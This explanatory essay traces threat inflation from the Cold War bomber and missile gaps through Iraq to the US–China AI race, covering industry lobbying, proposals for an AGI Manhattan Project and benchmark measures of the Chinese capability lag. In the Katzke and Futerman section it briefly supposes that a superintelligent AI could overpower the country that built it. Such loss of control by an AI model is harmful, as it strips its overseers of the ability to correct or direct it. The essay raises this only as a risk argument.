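# Threat inflation, from the missile gap to the US–China AI race

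## What is threat inflation, and what happened in the best-known cases?

In international relations, threat inflation is an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat beyond what disinterested analysis would justify (Thrall and Cramer 2009, *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*). "Elites" here covers presidents and ministers, military services, legislators, lobbyists and commentators. They may exaggerate how large the danger is or how soon it will arrive. The term came into common use after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but scholars also apply it to other cases, mostly from the Cold War. Writers now apply it to warnings about Chinese artificial intelligence and about AI itself.

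Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations into four groups that differ mainly over where the exaggeration starts. Realists argue that no government can be sure of another's intentions, so leaders plan for the worst case, and what looks like inflation in hindsight was often caution. A security dilemma makes matters worse, because one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Psychological theorists blame the way people handle information. People tend to explain a rival's arms purchases by its hostile character and their own by their circumstances, and they interpret new facts through beliefs they already hold. Constructivists look further back, to the national identity and shared ways of talking that make one country seem an enemy and another not. Domestic-politics explanations focus on incentives. Fear can win a military service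 its budget or a candidate votes, so both have reason to promote it.

A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, develops the incentive argument more fully. An ambitious defence policy concentrates its benefits on security agencies and others who make their living from it, while spreading its costs across all taxpayers. Taxpayers have little reason to study foreign missiles and no way to count them, so most of what the public hears about a threat comes from government or from analysts tied to it. Speakers can inflate a threat without lying if they describe a real possibility but leave out how unlikely it is.

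The definition is hard to apply because an estimate can be wrong without being inflated, as when a forecaster uses poor evidence fairly. "Disinterested analysis" therefore has to mean what a competent person with no stake in the answer could have concluded at the time, which is much harder to establish than whether the danger materialised. Even a fair-minded listener may struggle to tell a prudent warning from an inflated one, particularly when the speaker's job is to warn. It helps to ask what people claimed, what they knew then, what they found later, and who gained. Later findings show whether a claim was wrong, but only the evidence of the time shows whether the people who made it should have known better. Gain supplies a motive for exaggerating, but a person who profits from a warning may still believe it, and may be right.

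### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s, Americans feared a Soviet jet bomber, the Bison, which US analysts thought could reach the United States. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the period, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on how the scare grew. On 13 July 1955, American attachés at Moscow's Aviation Day counted 28 Bisons overhead, in formations of ten, nine and nine. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. It also guessed at the factory's floor space, assumed that two shifts of workers would become more efficient, and expected a second plant to open. It believed that Moscow wanted to strike a long list of American targets, which by American calculations would take about 500 bombers. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgement by the US intelligence agencies with dissents noted,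 forecast that the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons alone.

The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, and kept about 100 of a second heavy bomber, the Bear, in service. The agency's historians think the same ten Bisons circled past the reviewing stand repeatedly in 1955 to make the fleet look larger, but Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this.

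Better evidence than the air show was already coming in. CIA economists, who were used to estimating factory output from serial numbers, studied photographs of the bombers' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They inferred that the plant built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, which halved the estimated output. The Air Force answered that the sample was too small. It also had an interest in a high estimate, because a large Soviet bomber fleet was the best argument for a large American one. Army Intelligence, whose service competed with the Air Force for money, sided with the CIA.

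Forecasts of Soviet bomber numbers had been climbing since the displays of 1955, a year before the U-2, the CIA's high-altitude spy plane, first flew over the Soviet Union. Declassified histories do not support a popular version of this story that blames the U-2, in which a flight in July 1956 photographed some thirty Bisons at a single base and analysts multiplied them by the number of bases. The CIA's history of the aircraft (1992) reports that interpreters found no Bisons at any of the nine long-range bomber bases that the July flights covered. Based on those pictures, the White House refused the Air Force extra B-52s.

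But the correction spread slowly, because the agency kept the U-2 so secret that many of its own analysts never saw the photographs. Official estimates stayed too high until the end of 1957. Some members of Congress who noticed the falling numbers and didn't know about the aircraft suspected that either someone had inflated the old figures to get the Air Force more money or the White House had lowered the new ones to save money.

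### The missile gap

By then, fear of Soviet missiles was replacing fear of Soviet bombers. The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. In November, the American agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash effort. American plans called for 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The missile gap was the difference between these projections, and the argument was less about what the Soviets had than about what their leaders would choose to build. Kaplan argues that the figure of 500 had no solid evidence behind it, and that Air Force Intelligence had carried it over from the earlier forecast of Soviet bombers.

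Also in November 1957, a committee of outside experts under Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report on the country's defences. The Gaither report warned that Soviet missiles could soon destroy American bombers on the ground, and it urged a large programme of missiles and fallout shelters. The press soon learned its main points. The committee relied on official estimates and had no way of knowing how little evidence supported them.

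Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did as much as any American to sustain the alarm. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. He was bluffing, but CIA analysts who assessed such statements that June accepted the claim as fact. Such bluffs complicate any charge of threat inflation, because part of the error originates with the rival.

Bird and Bird also reprint a once-secret history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, who compared the forecasts of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

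| Date | Actual launchers | National Intelligence Estimate | Air Force figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Air Force agreed with the joint estimate for the period up to mid-1961 and gave higher figures only for later years. The joint estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times the true number, mainly because American analysts did not know about a Soviet decision to limit deployment. The first Soviet ICBM was cumbersome and could not hold its fuel for long, and in about 1958 the leadership apparently chose to field only a few and wait for a better model. In its June 1961 estimate, the CIA (1961) fairly explained why Soviet deployment was hard to predict. Such missiles were new to both countries, nobody knew how long it would take to deploy them in quantity, and American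 experience was a doubtful guide to Soviet practice.

Even so, evidence for lower estimates had been building for some time. By August 1958 the Soviets had test-fired six ICBMs, while engineers at Convair, which made the Atlas, thought a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use. A year later the total was 25, and a panel of CIA advisers that had expected 30 to 40 concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them.

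Officials who lowered the forecast were met with suspicion. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. A week later Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, opened a hearing by demanding to know why the method had changed. The change was sensible, but the administration was under attack for complacency, and many senators thought it was politically motivated.

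The agencies could not agree on a single forecast that August. In the State Department's declassified text of their estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the CIA director favours a Soviet programme of 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that colleagues who set it aside as insufficient were bound to overestimate. The Air Force answered that the cameras had not yet reached the right places. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, gave briefings claiming that missiles were hidden in barns and medieval monasteries.

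Satellites settled the question of the missile gap. In August 1960 the CIA's Corona programme recovered its first usable film, which covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, and over the following year interpreters ruled out one suspected site after another. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that the Soviet ICBM force was practically non-existent. That September the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, in a document reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). This was still an inference, because the agencies had good coverage of only a little over half of the likely deployment areas. The Air Force dissented with a figure of about 50. The joint forecast for mid-1963 was now 75 to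 125, which proved correct. The United States was in fact ahead, and Bird and Bird think it probably had been since 1959.

Many people had gained from the alarm. The Air Force wanted thousands of missiles. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, worked for Convair. Symington wanted to be president, as did John F. Kennedy, who made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 campaign. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what became of the earlier bomber gap and did not believe in the missile gap, but he would not reveal the U-2 to prove his point. Historians disagree about how much Kennedy knew. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, briefed him that July, but Dulles himself still forecast 400 Soviet launchers, so the briefing could hardly have settled the question.

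The Army and the Navy, by contrast, stood to gain from a small Soviet force, because it would weaken the Air Force's claim on the budget. Their colleagues discounted their low figures partly for that reason, but those figures were the closest to the truth. Knowing who gains from a claim is therefore a reason to check it, but doesn't replace checking it.

This evidence supports a narrower charge of threat inflation than the usual one. The 1957 forecast was a guess analysts made with almost no information, just after a real Soviet success. "Inflation" better describes the conduct of the Air Force in 1960, when it raised its figure for mid-1963 from 640 to 700 while repeated searches found nothing, and of politicians who presented a disputed forecast as settled fact.

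### Estimates that were too low

American estimators then made the opposite mistake. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, whose 1959 essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* had given the missile gap some intellectual respectability, charged in *Foreign Policy* that officials had for years underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. He had a case. *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, by the CIA's historians, concedes that estimators in the 1960s failed to foresee how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. The Soviet force grew from 91 launchers in mid-1963 to more than a thousand by 1970.

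Threat deflation means presenting a danger as smaller or less urgent than the evidence supports. A charge of deflation calls for the same caution as a charge of inflation, because a low forecast can also be an honest error. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), the political scientist Randall Schweller describes a separate problem, underbalancing, in which a state fails to respond adequately to a real and growing threat. His cases include Britain and France in the 1930s. He traces underbalancing largely to division at home. Leaders may disagree about the danger, or they may all recognize it but lack the domestic support to respond adequately.

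Wohlstetter's charge helped bring about the Team B exercise. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts draw their own conclusions from the agency's secret evidence. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, accused the CIA of playing down Soviet ambitions. Its members expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984; the true number was less than half that. They also found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and suggested that the Soviets might therefore have already deployed one unnoticed. This reasoning resembles the briefings about monasteries. Soviet secrecy was real, but once an analyst treats missing evidence as a sign of concealment, no search can lower the estimate. Pipes and Paul Nitze, another panel member, also belonged to the Committee on the Present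 Danger, which formed that November to campaign for higher military spending. The committee gained influence from the alarm. Ronald Reagan joined it, and as president he gave posts to many of its members.

### Iraq

In the autumn of 2002, George W. Bush's administration told Americans that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had ties to Al Qaeda. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Before the war, the State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented from the nuclear judgement in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, and Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes at the centre of the nuclear case were probably for rockets. In March 2003, before the invasion, UN nuclear inspectors in Iraq reported no evidence of a revived programme.

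Open debate did not catch the error over Iraq, although scholars often liken debate in a democracy to a marketplace where bad arguments lose because rivals can test them. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, judged the Bush administration's claims about Iraq greatly exaggerated and in some respects baseless, and blamed above all the executive's control of intelligence. The White House could publish the reports that helped its case and keep the doubts classified, and few outsiders could see all the evidence. Presidents also carry more authority on foreign affairs than their critics do, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 neither the press nor the opposition party pushed hard. Kaufmann points out that the claims served an existing aim, since Bush and his senior officials had been set on regime change in Baghdad since early 2001. Secrecy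 had also sheltered the missile gap claim, though in that case the president doubted the claim and kept quiet to protect a source.

Jane Cramer doubts in *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) that either executive power or public fear explains the failure. She dates the silencing of the opposition to early 2002, before most of the intelligence campaign. If she is right, control of intelligence cannot have started the silencing.

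Ronald Krebs challenged Kaufmann more directly in an exchange of letters, *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005). Thrall and Cramer cite Krebs for the realist view that a threat can always be interpreted in several ways, and that people can seldom tell at the time which interpretations are implausible. This is a fair defence of estimates that analysts make with little information, as they did in 1957. It is a weaker defence of the nuclear claims about Iraq in March 2003, when inspectors were visiting suspect sites there and the invasion cut their work short.

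## Who promotes the idea of an AI race with China, and what do they gain?

Race framing describes American and Chinese AI development as a contest that one side must win. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim trace how this idea spread and argue that American technology companies have used it to press for many policies, from military partnerships and chip export controls to lighter regulation. Liu retells much of the story in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

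### Where the idea came from

Liu dates the American fear to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor and consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest with the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. That November Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a national-security conference that the American lead would last about five years before China caught up "extremely quickly", according to *Eric Schmidt says America needs to 'get its act together'* (2017).

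Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on AI, many of whose members came from the industry. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, moved to the White House and helped prepare the export controls that the Biden administration imposed in October 2022.

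The evidence for this history is mostly public statements, submissions to government, advertisements, political spending, job histories and interviews with China specialists. It shows who used the China argument, when, and for which policy, but it can't show that they disbelieved what they said, because a sincere executive and a cynical one could have written the same submission. Liu accepts that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns.

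The critics also have funders with a stake. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits. It also supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist, and it funded two institutions that Liu credits with shaping Biden's policy, the research centre CSET and the think tank RAND. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Its money has gone to both advocates and critics of the race, though a foundation worried about AI catastrophes has an obvious reason to dislike an argument against safety rules.

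### Companies opposing regulation

Mark Zuckerberg was an early user of the argument. Testifying to the Senate in April 2018 about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, he warned that Chinese competitors would pull ahead if Congress restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition. His notes for the hearing, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes are better evidence of his motive than a speech would be, because they show him preparing the China argument as a defence against a specific threat to his company, but they don't show that he thought the argument was false.

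Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the general claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 used this claim against the California bill, which would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but opponents had raised several other objections, so it is unclear how much the China argument contributed. The next year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law.

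OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times. According to Liu, the company invoked the rivalry in every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Data centres are more closely tied to the rivalry than copyright is, because computing power clearly affects how good a country's models are, while a copyright exemption would save OpenAI money regardless of what China did. Google, in its own submission, asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful model quickly.

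The companies have since put money into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on American elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta, Facebook's parent company, started two super PACs and also funds the American Edge Project, whose television advertisements present AI as a race with China.

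Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 that would invite AI companies to submit their most advanced models to security agencies for testing, up to 90 days before release. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, had prompted the idea, and both Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the testing, as Kahn reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Between the night of 20 May and the next morning, Trump spoke to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and to Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies both develop advanced models. He then called off the signing and told reporters that the United States was leading China and that the order would get in the way.

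Other accounts suggest that China was only one of several reasons for the postponement. One source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was Trump's dislike of regulation, and another questioned why the Treasury should lead the search for security flaws. Some people interviewed for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives could not attend the signing. Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Musk and others had won over sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff.

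Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). A CNBC reporter called the order "slightly weaker" than expected (quoted in Ehsan, *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*, 2026). The objectors had won a twelve-day delay and a testing period one-third as long as originally proposed.

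In May, Trump held back because America was ahead, whereas in January 2025 Wang had wanted the government to act because America might fall behind. If being ahead and being behind are both reasons to go faster, a better estimate of the gap will not change the conclusion. In a related objection, contributors to Lawfare accept that a faster pace may bring some benefit, but argue that framing AI as a race makes a marginal gain seem like an overriding duty, and that policymakers then skip the comparison of benefits and drawbacks they would make for any other technology.

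The argument remained influential that autumn. In September Trump rejected a call by several AI executives to slow down, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI and announced a voluntary accord with the companies (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026). Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it (Stan, *'This is a start'*, 2026).

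Officials in Beijing reason in a similar way. Abiri points to China's July 2023 rules on generative AI, which kept strict content controls but dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. Chinese deliberations are closed, so this part of Abiri's case rests on public messages and successive versions of the rules. There are also signs of a security dilemma. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Liu about a Shanghai meeting in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

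### Defence-technology firms

Firms that sell AI to the armed forces gain more directly, because the government they warn is also their customer. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, has argued that either America will own AI or China and Russia will. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Karp's claim is too broad to check, and whether Wang's is right depends on whose spending one counts, since private investment in American AI labs far exceeds investment in Chinese ones.

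Liu presents such statements alongside figures on AI funding and contracts. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million Department of Defense deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts that could pay it up to $10 billion. Liu does not trace any contract to a particular warning. The military also had its own reasons to buy, and in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was already citing China's ambitions when he asked technology companies for help.

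Consumer AI companies have moved closer to this business. In December 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a joint television interview with Brian Schimpf, the head of the weapons maker Anduril, and warned that America's adversaries would use AI. Abiri notes that Google has quietly dropped a 2018 pledge not to use its AI for weapons.

Some critics speak of an "AI-industrial complex", echoing President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the military-industrial complex. They mean that the same circle of people sells AI to the state, warns it about China and helps decide what it buys. The host of the podcast Computer Says Maybe argues that calls to "beat China" secure almost unlimited money from Congress and make it acceptable to rush AI into the most dangerous military uses.

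Several Trump administration officials have ties to the technology industry. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology officials, was a managing director at Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, is an adviser to Karp, and David Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Musk's company xAI. These ties give the companies access and give officials a reason to listen. But a government that wanted to understand AI would also hire from the industry, and a contractor may know more than anyone else about what a rival could build. A group with a stake in the outcome can also be more accurate than its rivals, as the US Army was about Soviet missiles.

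### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The most ambitious proposal based on race framing is that the American government should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Altman's claim about China comes closest to plain threat inflation of all the claims in this history, because it was a factual claim about a specific programme.

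Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much fuller case in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning he shares with other advocates. They expect that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research. Progress will then no longer depend on the supply of human experts, and whoever is ahead will pull further ahead. The leader could use this advantage to develop new weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks strong enough to disarm even a nuclear power. If this is right, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and an American government would be reckless to ignore a Chinese competitor only slightly behind.

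Many people who say the US is in an AI race with China appear to mean it, but the idea is also good for business. Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy infrastructure, and shortly afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer puts the fund's holdings at over $1.5 billion. He gains if other people believe him, though a sincere forecaster would also bet on his own forecast.

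In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a report whose top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Helberg, then one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the 793-page report and found none, as he wrote the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommend an American race.

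Lovely also found basic errors, such as references to a non-existent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as a model. These suggest carelessness but have no bearing on China's intentions. The missing evidence is more serious, because the commissioners had every opportunity to present what they knew. Lovely does not rule out that China was racing. He appended to the article a reply from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who cites Steve Hsu, a longtime predictor that Chinese science would overtake the West. After meeting investors, researchers and officials in China in 2024, Hsu reported no interest there in an AI arms race. His report deserves some weight because it went against his usual hawkishness, though it is one visitor's impression.

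Gwern also asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two once it had won. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) turn a version of this worry into a formal objection. For the sake of argument, they grant the advocates' two main assumptions about artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and act to survive.

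From these premises they derive three dangers:

- China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was complete. It would hold back only if it did not grasp the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself.
- An AI able to overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower the country that built it. The very fast progress that would make the advantage decisive is also the condition under which loss of control is most likely, and a race leaves less time for safety work.
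- The few people who controlled such a system would hold enormous power at home, probably too much for American democracy to survive.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, the remedy is an agreement that each country can verify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

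This objection would hold even if China were racing as hard as Helberg said, so it is not a charge of threat inflation. Its weak point is verification, because a government that doubted it could detect a secret project might still prefer to race. Aschenbrenner has a different answer. He expects the United States to get clearly ahead first and then offer China a deal, which assumes that China would wait.

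Washington did not take up the recommendation. In November 2024 Schmidt told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind China, as The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. The next month, Katzke and Futerman noted that the idea was gaining political influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Yet in March 2025 Schmidt, Wang and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published a paper that argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI, according to TechCrunch. Wang had bought his newspaper advertisement six weeks earlier, so even a prominent promoter of the race did not favour every policy it might justify. Some of Trump's advisers rejected the premise. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. By the autumn of 2026 the administration was relying on private companies and a voluntary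 accord.

### Opposite policies from the same threat

Companies that use the race framing want opposite policies on chip exports, which suggests that no single industry interest lies behind it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants tighter export controls and warns that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks agrees with Nvidia because he would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to develop its own.

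The two camps mean different things by winning. Anthropic and many Biden officials think the US must build a very powerful AI system before a rival does, so denying China chips makes sense to them. Sacks thinks America wins if most of the world uses American hardware and software. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift towards Sacks's view partly to technology businesses that had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, object that a two-sided picture neglects third countries, whose markets are what the US and China are competing for in Sacks's version of the race.

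The split reappeared in August 2026, when Nvidia and other technology companies protested because the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run (Hess, *US still pinning down AI approach*, 2026). They were opposing a measure that would follow naturally from years of warnings about China.

Each company's position fits its business. Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need them. Anthropic and OpenAI's stance on the May 2026 order is harder to explain this way, since they supported testing that would have applied to their own models. Separate interests explain the disagreements better than a single industry interest does, but a critic can find a selfish motive for almost any position a company takes. The accuracy of the companies' warnings about China depends on what China can do and what it is trying to build.

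## How close is China in AI, and could the threat be underrated?

Most warnings about Chinese AI claim both that Chinese models are close behind American ones and that Beijing is racing to build AGI first. These claims need different evidence, because anyone can test a Chinese model once it is public, but outsiders can only infer the government's plans from its documents, spending and behaviour.

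### How far behind are Chinese models?

Analysts often express the gap in AI capability as a lag, the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher. From 2023 to late 2025 this lag averaged seven months. It was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook the original GPT-4.

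Epoch AI has a newer estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This is close to the gap between China and the US, because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Between January and late May 2026, the open models trailed by four months on average. That estimate uses a generous rule, which counts an open model as caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better in statistical terms. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies don't release all their best models.

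The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag. On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had yet tested, was about eight months behind. CAISI uses models' answers to the same questions to estimate both how hard each question is and how capable each model is. By this measure, DeepSeek's model was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched American models that were only two months old.

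The choice of tests explains much of the difference. These are some of the scores that CAISI recorded for DeepSeek's model and for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (SMT 2025) | 96% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
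| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public, so outsiders cannot check them. CAISI also built PortBench itself, and an American agency is not a disinterested judge of a Chinese product. It weighted its five subjects equally, so three of its nine tests, the last three in the table, make up about half of the total. But keeping tests private stops developers from training models on the answers. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions. The widest gap in the table is on the hacking challenges, which CAISI has since described as a public benchmark. The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work, but a different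 weighting would have changed the eight-month figure.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests a shorter lag. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model in June. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and similar in hacking ability to a four-month-old Anthropic model. But CAISI reported no results on abstract puzzles for GLM-5.2, so part of the improvement since DeepSeek's model may come from the change in tests.

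### Why the gap can be 2.7% or eight months

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". It relied on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In March 2026 the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, which the report gives as 2.7%.

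Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players is meaningful. With a 39-point gap, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated American model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, which is a small advantage. The 2.7% figure is much less informative because the scale has no true zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, voters would still prefer the American model 56% of the time, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the percentage gap would grow to 8.4%.

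CAISI's scale has the same form, with a 400-point lead meaning ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. These results are compatible with Stanford's, because two models can please users almost equally with everyday answers while one is far better at breaking into a computer network. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

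Press reports that give the gap as a percentage need similar care. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper and has its own reasons to report that China is catching up. Neither figure can be converted into months, and the two can be compared only if they come from the same test.

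The argument sharpened on 16 July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model tied with OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's text ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the old estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

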